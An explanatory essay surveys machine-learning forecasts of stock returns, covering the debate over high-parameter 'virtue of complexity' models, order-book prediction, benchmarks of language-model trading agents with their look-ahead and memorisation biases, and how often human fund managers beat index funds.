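An investor who could forecast the market would hold more shares before good months and fewer before bad ones, a strategy called market timing. Economists have usually tried this with a handful of inputs, because monthly returns are too few and too noisy to estimate many weights reliably. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues instead for models with more parameters than observations. It proves, under certain assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with these larger models.

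One surprising test trains a model on only 12 months of data at a time. Each month supplies 15 inputs, such as the market's dividends relative to its price, interest rates, inflation and the latest market return. *The Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides (Kelly, 2025), describes how software turns these inputs into as many as 12,000 features. For each feature, the software multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds up the results and applies a wave-shaped function such as the sine. A regression then fits one weight to each feature. The result is a two-layer neural network in which training adjusts only the second layer.

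After each forecast, the 12-month window moves forward a month and the software refits the weights. The simulated investor buys the market in proportion to the forecast, or bets against it if the forecast is negative. On data from 1926 to 2020, this gave an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Holding the market did slightly better, but Kelly reports that most of the strategy's return was alpha. An investor who already held shares could therefore have gained by adding the strategy.

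### How shrinkage makes this possible

With 12,000 weights and 12 observations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The software picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which keeps the forecasts from becoming extreme.

Suppose there is only one training month, in which the market rose 4% and every feature equalled 1. A model with one feature needs a weight of 4% to fit this. With P features, the smallest weights that fit are 4%/P each. Now suppose that in a later month each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The forecast is a sum of P small random terms, and its typical size is

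4% / √P

That is 4% with one feature, 0.4% with 100 and 0.04% with 10,000. All of these models fit the past perfectly, but the largest makes almost no forecast for a month that doesn't resemble the past.

The dangerous case is a model with about as many weights as observations. Only one set of weights then fits the data, and it usually includes some enormous ones. As the model grows past this point, the error falls again, a pattern that researchers call double descent. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give a formula for the case where the inputs contain no information. If the features are independent and equally variable, the noise that the model has learned increases its average squared error by

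1 / (features per observation − 1)

times the noise variance. With 24 features and 12 months, the error doubles. With 12,000 features, it rises by only 0.1%.

Researchers can shrink the weights further with ridge regression, which minimises

average squared error + z × (sum of squared weights)

A larger z makes large weights more costly. Kelly and colleagues got their highest Sharpe ratio with z at 1,000.

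Shrinkage explains why a huge model needn't fail badly, but not why it should make money. Kelly argues that more features let the model approximate the true relationship more closely. In the theory, expected trading profit keeps rising with the number of features, and risk also falls beyond the dangerous point. Kelly advises researchers to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

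The theory also implies that a forecast with a negative R² can be profitable. Suppose a forecast has a correlation of 0.1 with returns but varies as much as the returns themselves. Its R² is −80% because its predictions are far too extreme. Dividing every forecast by ten raises the R² to 1%. An investor who bets in proportion to the forecast gets the same Sharpe ratio either way, since every bet shrinks by the same factor.

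### Nagel's objection

Dividend ratios and interest rates change slowly, so economists normally want decades of data to learn how they relate to returns. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) argues that the model does not learn these relationships from 12 months of data, and that its forecasts are close to those of a simple momentum rule.

When a regression of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data. Each return's weight depends mainly on how closely that month's inputs resemble the current ones. With thousands of random features, the resemblance between two months is approximately

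exp(−2 × distance²)

where the distance is measured between their two sets of 15 inputs. With a long history, this would be a sensible way to forecast. The model would find past months that resembled the present, perhaps decades apart, and average the returns that followed them.

With only 12 months to search, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because the inputs change slowly. Recent returns therefore get the most weight, which makes the forecast a bet on momentum. When the inputs are volatile, the distances between months grow and all the weights shrink, so the bets get smaller.

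Nagel wrote a rule that does this directly. It gives the latest return a weight of 12, the one before it 11 and so on down to 1, then divides the total by the average variance of the inputs. The rule uses no random features or regression, yet its information ratio (alpha divided by the volatility of the return that the market doesn't explain) was 0.39, against 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model. After Nagel accounted for the model's exposure to the rule, the model's alpha fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

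To test whether the model had learned from the data that momentum works, Nagel added an artificial pattern to the real returns so that they tended to reverse. A model that was learning from returns should have started betting on reversals, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The actual model kept making the same momentum bets and lost money.

In another test, Nagel removed most of the information about returns from the inputs but preserved how slowly the inputs moved and when they were volatile. The model earned nearly the same alpha as before. This also casts doubt on whether the strategy's reduced holdings before recessions were a sign of learning, as Kelly and colleagues had thought. The inputs tend to become more volatile around then, which shrinks the bets automatically.

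The two sides disagree about where the profit came from, not about the calculations. Nagel used the original team's data and matched their figures exactly when following their method.

 

Nagel's criticism is strongest for short training windows, though the model behaved similarly with five- and ten-year windows. It applies less clearly to networks like Gu's, which trained on decades of returns from thousands of shares.

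### Other critics and the reply

Guo and colleagues compare the model with an even simpler rule, which bets in proportion to the market's average return over the past 12 months. They also change the regression so that shrinking the weights pulls the forecast towards this average instead of zero. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios.

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
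| Past year's average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, almost no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The last strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the 12-month average. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found a correlation of 0.975 between the average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised model. Both strategies did well before 1975 and worse than the market afterwards.

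Guo's team then replaced the 12 months of features used for each forecast with a block from a randomly chosen period, and repeated the whole test 100 times. In about two-thirds of these runs, the model had a higher Sharpe ratio than it did with the right inputs.

They also question whether the model is complex. Statisticians can measure a model's effective number of parameters by how strongly its fitted values respond to the training data. An ordinary regression with 15 inputs has 16, counting the average. A model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion has about one. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty based on the data, the 12,000-feature model typically had about 2.5 effective parameters.

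Nagel describes several other objections. Berk noted that the original Sharpe ratios were averages over 1,000 sets of random features, which no investor could have earned. Buncic averaged the forecasts before calculating the Sharpe ratio, and the advantage of larger models disappeared. Fallahgoul calculated that the training samples were too small for anyone to learn a complex relationship. By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged the findings, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025).

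Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on their theory or results. Against Buncic, they rightly point out that an average of many small models is itself a large model. They also argue, as Guo and colleagues report, that rules based on the volatility of the inputs describe the model better than Nagel's rule does. But a better description of the model's bets doesn't show that the model learned those bets from the data. Their distinction between "nominal" and "effective" complexity at least gives both sides shared terms, since much of the argument is about whether a heavily shrunken model should count as complex.

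### Why a network can settle on a constant

Guo and colleagues prove that if the inputs contain no information, the best penalty is infinite, which shrinks every weight to zero and makes the model always forecast the historical average. When they chose the penalty by testing each candidate on the latest month, they ended up with the largest candidate in 48% of months.

A faint but real signal can lead to nearly the same result. Suppose a network's raw forecast is the true signal plus an independent error from the noise it has learned. If we multiply the forecast by a, the average squared error (apart from irreducible noise) is

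(1 − a)² × signal variance + a² × error variance

This is lowest when

a = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

If the signal makes up 1% of the variance in returns and the learned noise 20%, the best a is 1/21. The network should therefore shrink its forecast by about 95%, which makes it nearly constant. The shrunken forecast improves R² by only about 0.05 percentage points. An engineer who stops training when accuracy on new data no longer improves could easily miss a gain that small and end up with a constant forecast.

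*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) cites a related result by Shen and Xiu. When signals are weak and there are many inputs, ridge regression beats a forecast of zero only with a substantial penalty.

Kang (2026), in *The Limits of Complexity*, describes an LSTM trained to predict the next day's return on 2,439 Korean shares from ten days of buying and selling by foreign, institutional and individual investors. The model ended up always predicting the average return and giving all ten days equal weight. A simple ranking based on the same kind of data had a Sharpe ratio of 1.30.

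This is weak evidence against deep learning. Kang writes that the LSTM's forecasts never varied but also reports a correlation between them and returns, which is impossible if the forecasts were constant. The better-performing linear model predicted the direction correctly 47.5% of the time, the same as the LSTM. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM also found a signal in daily returns, so an LSTM's forecasts don't always collapse to a constant.

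### The limits-to-learning gap

A constant forecast could mean that there is no signal or that there is too little data to learn it. *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, which Kelly and Malamud wrote with Zhimin Chen, proposes a way to tell these apart. It starts from the fact that a ridge regression's forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes:

forecast = k₁y₁ + k₂y₂ + … + kₙyₙ

Each outcome y is a signal plus noise, so the forecast contains the same weighted sum of old noise. If the noise in different months is independent and has variance σ², this learned noise has variance

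σ² × (k₁² + k₂² + … + kₙ²)

The limits-to-learning gap, L, is the sum in brackets averaged over the test months. For a plain average of 12 returns, each k is 1/12 and L is 12 × (1/12)², or about 0.08. L depends only on the inputs and the method, so researchers can calculate it without knowing the outcomes.

On new data, the model's average squared error includes the new noise, σ², and the learned noise, Lσ². It may also get the signal itself wrong, which can only add to the error. So, with enough data,

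average squared error ≥ σ² × (1 + L)

Let R*² be the score of someone who knew the true signal. Dividing both sides by the variance of the outcome gives 1 − R² ≥ (1 − R*²)(1 + L), and rearranging this gives

R*² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L)

Suppose a model has an R² of −5% and L is 0.3. Then R*² is at least (−0.05 + 0.3)/1.3, or 19%. If the outcomes were pure noise, we'd expect the model to have an R² of −30%. It did much better, so it must have learned some real signal, although the noise it also learned hid that signal.

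### Could the market be 20% predictable?

Chen, Kelly and Malamud trained models with up to 20,000 random features on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. They estimated that at least 20% of the variation in the market's monthly return was predictable in principle, although the models they used to calculate this lower bound had a negative R². The best models they tried had an R² of 1% to 2%.

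The 20% comes from one way of generating the features. After allowing for sampling error, the bound was 19% with those features and 9% with another kind. Each figure is also the highest from many model sizes, and picking the highest favours estimates that are too high by luck.

As a check, the researchers calculated bounds for 13 other financial series. For the interest rate on Treasury bills, the bound and their best model's result were both 10%. Across all 14 series, one set of bounds had a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² achieved. But without one series, the share of earnings that companies pay as dividends, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.3.

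An R*² of 20% would surprise most economists. By the formula used earlier for share forecasts, someone who knew the signal would predict the market's direction correctly in about 65% of months. The researchers' equations imply that timing the market would earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, more than three times the ratio that holding it has earned. Trading costs couldn't explain why nobody earns this profit, because trading the whole market costs very little.

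Such large swings in expected returns would also be hard to explain as rewards for risk. If the market beats the risk-free rate by 0.7% a month on average and monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, an R*² of 20% means the expected return itself has a standard deviation of about 2.2%. In more than a third of months, a fully informed investor would expect shares to do worse than cash, and it's hard to see why such an investor would hold shares in those months.

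Chen, Kelly and Malamud acknowledge that their result challenges standard theories. They explain it by saying that investors have the same limited data, so they can't learn the signal either. This explanation would be compatible with the efficient market hypothesis.

The bound could also be too high because it assumes that noise is independent from month to month and has constant variance, whereas real markets have calm and turbulent periods. Suppose there is no signal, L is 1, and the noise variance is 25% higher in the test period than in training. The model would score −80% instead of −100%, and the formula would wrongly imply that at least 10% of the variation is predictable.

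The researchers tried to prevent this by dividing each return by its recent volatility and capping extreme values. In simulations with changing volatility, their bound held after they allowed for sampling error. This is reassuring, but simulated markets may lack whatever feature of real markets would make the bound fail. A model that achieved an R² near 20% on new data would be far more convincing.

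Kelly works for the investment firm AQR, and Malamud consults for it. AQR lists their reply to critics among its research. A firm that sells investment strategies based on statistical models benefits if people believe complex models work. This is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

### What an order book shows

Data is no longer scarce when predicting prices a few seconds ahead. An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest offer to buy is $50.00, for 600 shares, and the lowest offer to sell is $50.01, for 200 shares. The one-cent gap between them is called the spread. The price rises if buyers take the 200 shares before sellers fill the order for 600, and falls if the order for 600 is filled first.

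If small orders arrive and disappear at random, at the same rate on both sides, the chance that the price rises first is about

(2/π) × arctan(600/200) ≈ 80%

Real order books are less informative than this, because traders cancel orders, hide the full size of their orders and react to each other. The signal is still much stronger than any in monthly returns, and the outcome is known within seconds. A forecaster who was right 53% of the time would need about 160 years of monthly forecasts to prove it, but the price of a heavily traded share can change enough times in a day to test as many forecasts.

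Sirignano and Cont (2019), in *Universal Features of Price Formation in Financial Markets*, trained an LSTM on billions of orders and trades in American shares. The network used the recent history of the order book to predict whether the price would next move up or down. A single network trained on many shares was more accurate than networks trained on one share each. It also worked on shares that were not in its training data, and its accuracy remained stable over time.

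This contrasts with monthly forecasting, where patterns fade as traders discover them. Part of the reason is probably that exchanges match orders by fixed rules, so a short queue of sellers tends to run out quickly whatever the company does. A network can learn this from one stock and apply it to another, much as DeepMind's network can learn about hurricanes from ordinary weather.

Later tests were less encouraging. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (Prata, Masi and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 models that researchers had mostly developed on a small public dataset of Finnish shares from 2010. All 15 did significantly worse on newer Nasdaq data. This suggests that many published scores partly reflect tuning to one dataset, though it doesn't contradict Sirignano and Cont, who used far more data.

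### Spreads and delays

In the example above, even a perfect forecast of the next price change would earn nothing for a trader who buys and sells immediately. The trader pays $50.01 to buy. If the price rises by one cent, the highest offer to buy becomes $50.01, so the trader breaks even. If the price falls by one cent, the trader can sell for only $49.99 and loses two cents. With 80% accuracy, the average loss is 0.4 cents a share before fees.

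A trader can avoid paying the spread by placing an offer to buy at $50.00 and waiting. But that offer joins the back of a queue of 600 shares, and it is most likely to be filled when many people are selling and the price is about to fall. Forecasts can still help the trader decide when to cancel the offer, though *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) finds that accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to profitable trades.

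Speed matters because everyone can see the same order book. When only 200 shares are left at $50.01, several firms may try to buy them at once, and only the fastest will succeed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) found about one such race a minute for each large British share, using messages from the London Stock Exchange. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A large network may take longer than that to calculate a forecast, so a simpler model on faster hardware can win the trade even if its prediction is worse.

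Some firms appear to profit from this kind of forecasting. XTX Markets, a London trading company, describes machine-learned price forecasts as the core of its business. It says it trades about $250 billion a day and has more than 25,000 of the graphics chips used to train neural networks. In 2025 it was building a data centre complex in Finland, planned to cost more than €1 billion.

A company probably wouldn't spend that much on computing if its forecasts were worthless. But outsiders can't tell how much of a trading firm's profit comes from better predictions, because firms don't publish their models' accuracy and also make money by earning the bid-ask spread and managing risk well.

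## Language models as stock traders

A network trained on price charts uses only prices and trading volume. A language model can also read the news and compare companies, so developers have begun letting language models trade shares. In controlled tests, these models have not picked shares better than chance. A few developers report beating the market, but their records are too short to rule out luck.

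### How a language model places an order

A trading agent is a program that asks a language model what to buy and sell. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes one in a test called rta-bench-1, which replays past markets:

1. After the close of every fifth trading day, the program writes a prompt. It covers the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and 56 large American companies, each with its recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines.
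2. The model replies with a list of orders, such as buying one share until it makes up a tenth of the portfolio. An empty list means no change.
3. The program fills the orders at the next day's opening price and subtracts trading costs. The agent can hold up to ten shares and can't short or borrow.
4. The next prompt shows the model how its holdings have done.

This cycle doesn't change the model's weights, so unlike the event forecasters described earlier, which trained on thousands of resolved questions, the agent never trains on its profits and losses. It relies on what the model has already learned, largely from text that people wrote. More elaborate agents give several models different roles, such as analyst and risk manager.

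### Two weeks in Alpha Arena

Live contests are the most visible tests of trading agents. In Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology shares over four two-week rounds, with different instructions and $10,000 per model in each round. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). In an earlier cryptocurrency contest, four of six models lost money and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

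Two weeks is far too short to show which model is best. If a portfolio has a volatility of 20% a year, luck typically moves its value by 20%/√26, or about 4%, over two weeks. An agent good enough to beat the market by ten percentage points a year would gain only an extra 0.4% in that time, a tenth as much.

The losses are harder to blame on luck. If each result were an independent coin flip, six or fewer profits out of 32 would happen less than once in 3,000 contests. The results weren't independent, since the models traded similar shares in the same weeks, but the models also traded too much, which makes losses more likely. In the round where Grok 4.20 had the contest's best result, it made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. So Alpha Arena is some evidence that these agents waste money on trading, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can forecast.

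Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading contests between language models. At least one model made money in each contest, but the median model did so in only two. With enough models, we'd expect at least one to make money even if none had any skill.

Agents that people used outside contests have a longer record. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by thousands of these agents in two systems. Neither system's agents showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall, and one system's agents lost money and did worse than a benchmark of retail traders. Users wrote many of the agents' instructions, so poor instructions may explain some of the losses.

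### When the model already knows what happened

A backtest can cover years instead of weeks, but it has the same look-ahead bias as tests of event forecasting. If a model is trained on text from 2025, its training data includes reports of which companies' shares collapsed in 2022.

Wang tested whether a language model has memorized past stock returns by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual returns, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is low enough to be due to chance. A forecast that explains 1% of the variation in returns has a correlation of only 0.1 with them, so even a little memorization could outweigh any real skill in a backtest.

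Recognising a company can also change what a model does. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example found while building KTD-FIN, a test of trading agents on Chinese shares. For market data, the model Step-3.5-Flash had only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. When it could see the share codes, it justified one purchase by calling the company a "defensive blue-chip", which it can't have learned from those numbers. When the codes were hidden and the numbers stayed the same, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

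KTD-FIN therefore replaces share codes with aliases and dates with day numbers, including in any data the model looks up. The researchers tested this by asking ten models to identify 200 disguised shares and dates. No model's first guess at the share was right more than 3% of the time. Even with five guesses at the share and about a week of leeway on the date, no model got both right more than 1.5% of the time.

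Remembering the past doesn't always help a model trade. Wang ran the same agents with and without real names. The agents that saw the names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also held more shares. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the names did not improve its forecasts.

Memory may have mattered more around company earnings announcements. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's name and the dates, and asked which way the company's shares would move. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training data ended and 53.3% of the time for later ones. No more than 169 of the 598 announcements were in the later group, so chance alone could explain the drop. But an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also did worse after its training cutoff. When it could see company names, it earned 0.33% per announcement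 before the cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement afterwards.

### News that arrives too early

A backtest can leak future information to a model even if the model's training data doesn't cover the test period. American exchanges normally close at 4 p.m., and companies often publish their results soon afterwards. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone, which pairs a 4:05 p.m. headline with that day's closing price and lets the simulated trader buy at a price from before the news.

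Wang measured the effect with data from 2026 and a simple rule of buying a company's shares for a day after a headline that it beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and shorting them after a miss or a cut.

| How the test handles news | Average result per trade |
|---|---|
| Matched by date, traded from one close to the next | +32.0 basis points |
| Matched by minute, traded from the next opening price | −6.7 basis points |

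A basis point is 0.01%, so someone who earned 32 basis points every trading day would more than double their money in a year. All of the profit came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. When headlines were matched by date, these earned 103 basis points per trade, so the other trades must have lost money on average even in the flawed test.

Some signal remains after matching by the minute. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of each day's headlines, its ratings had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, measured from the opening price. This correlation is weak but probably not due to chance, and it is higher than the 0.005 achieved by counting positive and negative words. However, the top-rated shares changed almost completely every day, so trading costs of 2.7 basis points on each purchase or sale would wipe out the profit.

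Wang also concludes that a headline's effect is mostly over by the time an agent can trade, but the evidence is weaker. For ten large companies in 2026, shares moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. Someone who traded at that point and held until the next day's close would have made a further 0.41% after costs. This further gain could easily be luck, but it doesn't show that the effect was mostly over.

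### Ten models trading Chinese shares

In KTD-FIN's main test, ten models from ten companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, traded disguised shares from the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. The test ran from January 2024 to April 2026. Each day, a model could use six software tools to look up prices and price-based measures before submitting orders. It had no access to news or company accounts.

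Five of the ten models look skilled if judged only by returns, because their median runs beat the index, which gained 37%. Among them, Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85%, GPT-5.5 61% and Claude Opus 4.7 59%.

Zhu and colleagues then worked out where the returns came from. For each day, they fitted a regression across all the shares:

share's return = common return + returns from nine styles + remainder

The styles include momentum, volatility and how easily investors can trade a share. A portfolio's average remainder measures selection, or whether the model picked shares that did better than others of the same style. The table shows five of the ten models. Its figures are percentages averaged over several runs, so the totals differ from the median returns above.

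| Model | Total | Selection | Styles | Common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Nine of the ten models lost money on stock selection, and the exception, Claude Opus 4.7, roughly broke even on it. Qwen's high return came from the general rise in shares and from holding styles of stock that did well. The four models with the worst stock selection also traded the most, as in Alpha Arena.

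This definition of skill is demanding because the nine styles are calculated from prices and volumes, the only data the models saw. The regression therefore attributes to the styles much of what anyone could have learned from that data. Fischer and Krauss's network relied heavily on short-term reversal, so it would lose some of its alpha in the same way.

But an investor can hold these styles without a language model. Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on earlier Chinese data to forecast returns from nine price-based measures. Training took between five minutes and four hours. One model, a small transformer, gained 60%, about the same as GPT-5.5, but its Sharpe ratio was 1.61, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5.5. Luck typically moves a Sharpe ratio by about 0.7 over 27 months, so the difference doesn't prove that the transformer was better. Still, GPT-5.5's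 general knowledge gave it no obvious advantage over a model trained on outcome labels.

### Ninety-one runs on American shares

rta-bench-1 has a similar aim but includes news and three different markets: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026 up to November 11. Wang tested six small and mid-size models in 91 runs, some with real names and some disguised. The table shows average returns in the disguised runs. The trend-following rule buys and sells based on moving averages.

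| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |

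All six models beat the market in 2022, but only because they kept more than half of their money in cash while shares fell. Holding cash hurt their returns in 2020. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang subtracted the part of each run's return explained by its exposure to the market, company size, growth and momentum. None of the 91 remaining returns, or alphas, was statistically significant. In the median run, those exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

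The lack of a significant result in any single run is only weak evidence that the agents lacked skill, because each run lasted about a year. Luck typically moved a run's alpha by about seven percentage points, so an agent that truly beat the market by 5% a year would usually fail the significance test. The average alpha across all runs is more informative: it was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these models as a group almost certainly had no useful skill.

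The agents' individual trades show the same thing. Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, a run's real trades ranked at the 54th percentile against these random versions, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The shares the agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

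The news didn't help much either. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive headlines. But when Wang hid the headlines from two of them, their returns fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average, well within the margin of error.

Luck also makes the models hard to rank. Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in random seed (the number that sets the aliases) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models' average returns were only 8.7 points apart.

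The agents were better at following rules. An instruction to keep at least 30% in cash when markets were uncertain or falling cut GPT-5.6 Luna's stock holdings by 30 percentage points. Wang suggests using agents to carry out a strategy that already works rather than to find one.

None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026, so these results can't show how the strongest would perform. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a positive alpha in two of the three periods, but it had only one disguised run in each, so its average could be off by eight points in either direction. Newer models forecast events better. Claude Opus 5, for example, beat Claude Opus 4.8 by a clear margin on FutureSearch's test of resolved questions. But as the prediction markets showed, a forecaster can be very accurate and still add no information beyond what the price already reflects.

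### A gain with the names hidden

At least one test with disguised shares has gone better. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that combines a language model with two other networks. Each day, four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash rate every company in the S&P 500, one each on momentum, news, risk, and whether the price has moved too far. A second network compares the agents' ratings and written explanations across companies, and a third, trained by trial and error on past data, divides the money among 20 shares.

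From January to August 2025, BlindTrade gained 32% after costs, compared with 8.5% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.40 and the fund's was 0.64. Jeon and Lee repeated the test with 20 random seeds, and BlindTrade beat the fund every time.

But those 20 runs all traded in the same seven months, so they show only that the result didn't depend on the seed. Over seven months, luck in the market typically moves a Sharpe ratio by about 1.3, which is more than BlindTrade's lead. Jeon and Lee also extended the test back to January 2024, using a model trained on data up to 2023. That model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.69, compared with 1.06 for the fund.

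The language model also contributed less than the main result suggests. Without its ratings and explanations, the system still had a Sharpe ratio of 1.14 in 2025. Jeon and Lee didn't compare results for disguised and named shares, so they can't say how much the disguise mattered.

### FutureSearch's portfolio

FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, claims to have beaten the market by predicting companies' profits instead of their share prices. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* argues that a share's long-term value depends on the cash the company will pay its owners. AI agents can research this for every company in the S&P 500 for about $10,000, whereas FutureSearch estimates that experts would need at least 1,000 hours. This could plausibly give the agents an advantage, because no single analyst can study 500 companies in that much detail.

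On August 5, 2025, FutureSearch's agents forecast each company's revenue, profit margin and payments to shareholders up to 2035. FutureSearch then built a simulated portfolio that bought the most undervalued share in each industry and shorted the most overvalued half. By May 2026, it was reporting a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an alpha of 21% a year.

FutureSearch's results page showed a much smaller lead by August 10, 2026. The portfolio had gained 27.5% in a year, compared with 23.5% for the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51, and its alpha to 10.9%. These figures exclude dividends, trading costs and the cost of borrowing shares to short.

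The alpha is positive mainly because the portfolio carried about half of the market's risk. This alpha adjusts only for the market as a whole, so some of it could come from an investing style such as buying cheap shares. The published figures also imply that luck would typically move one year's alpha by about 13 percentage points, so an alpha of 10.9% is unremarkable.

Alexander reports that a founder of FutureSearch claims the company is beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins. FutureSearch's results in August were more mixed, with simulated portfolios up 49.8% on Kalshi and down 19.6% on Polymarket.

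### How long a record would settle the question

The time needed to prove skill depends on the information ratio (alpha relative to its volatility). By the standard used earlier for share forecasts, a trader needs about

(2.8 / information ratio)² years

| Information ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 |

At FutureSearch's first-year ratio of about 0.85, reliably detecting outperformance would take roughly 11 years. If its alpha stayed at exactly 10.9%, the result would become statistically significant after five or six years. The record rests on forecasts from a single day, and FutureSearch says it no longer actively updates the stock-forecasting tool.

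Developers replace their models every few months, so no model will build up a ten-year trading record. Scoring each trade separately gives more evidence per year, but detecting a small advantage still takes many trades. In rta-bench-1, 9,101 trades were enough to detect an average advantage of about 0.3% over five days. An advantage of 0.1% over five days would be worth about 5% a year to an investor, and detecting it would take roughly 70,000 similar trades. An agent could make that many within a few years by trading thousands of different stocks instead of 56.

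A convincing record would also have to consist of trades made after the model's training data ended, and include real trading costs and every portfolio the developer started. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his personal blog that no trading bot he tracked had shown a lasting advantage, according to ThinkAdvisor. He also expects anyone whose agent starts to work to keep quiet about it, so a convincing record may never become public.

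## Human fund managers against learned models, in simulation and with real money

Language models haven't traded long enough to prove much, but human fund managers have decades of public results. Most managers do worse than an index fund, which holds every share in an index such as the S&P 500. In simulations, learned models have beaten most managers by a wide margin. Some hedge funds, private funds for institutions and wealthy people, have also used learned models to trade real money. As a group, these funds beat other hedge funds until about 2017 but have had no measurable advantage since.

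### How often managers beat an index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, regularly counts how many actively managed funds do better than a matching index after fees. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of active large-cap American funds did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Only 38% of emerging-market funds did worse than their index in the same six months.

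The results are worse over longer periods. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that only 5% of active funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies survived for ten years and beat a passive equivalent. Among funds that buy large, cheaply valued companies, 25.5% did. In Europe, 94% of equity funds fell behind over ten years, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Europe Mid-Year 2026* (2026).

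Costs explain much of this. All investors together own the whole market, so the average dollar earns the market's return before costs and less after them. But S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* shows that 67% of large-cap American accounts managed for institutions did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. One likely reason is that a few giant companies make up much of the index but a smaller share of most managers' portfolios.

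Some managers may still be skilled. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that none of the midcap funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there over five years, and suggests that good results often come from luck. But this test is hard to pass even with skill. If a fund has to finish in the top quarter every year, a manager skilled enough to have a 50% chance each year would stay there for four more years only one time in 16, compared with one in 256 by luck alone.

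Beating most managers is therefore a low bar for a learned model, since an index fund does it without forecasting anything.

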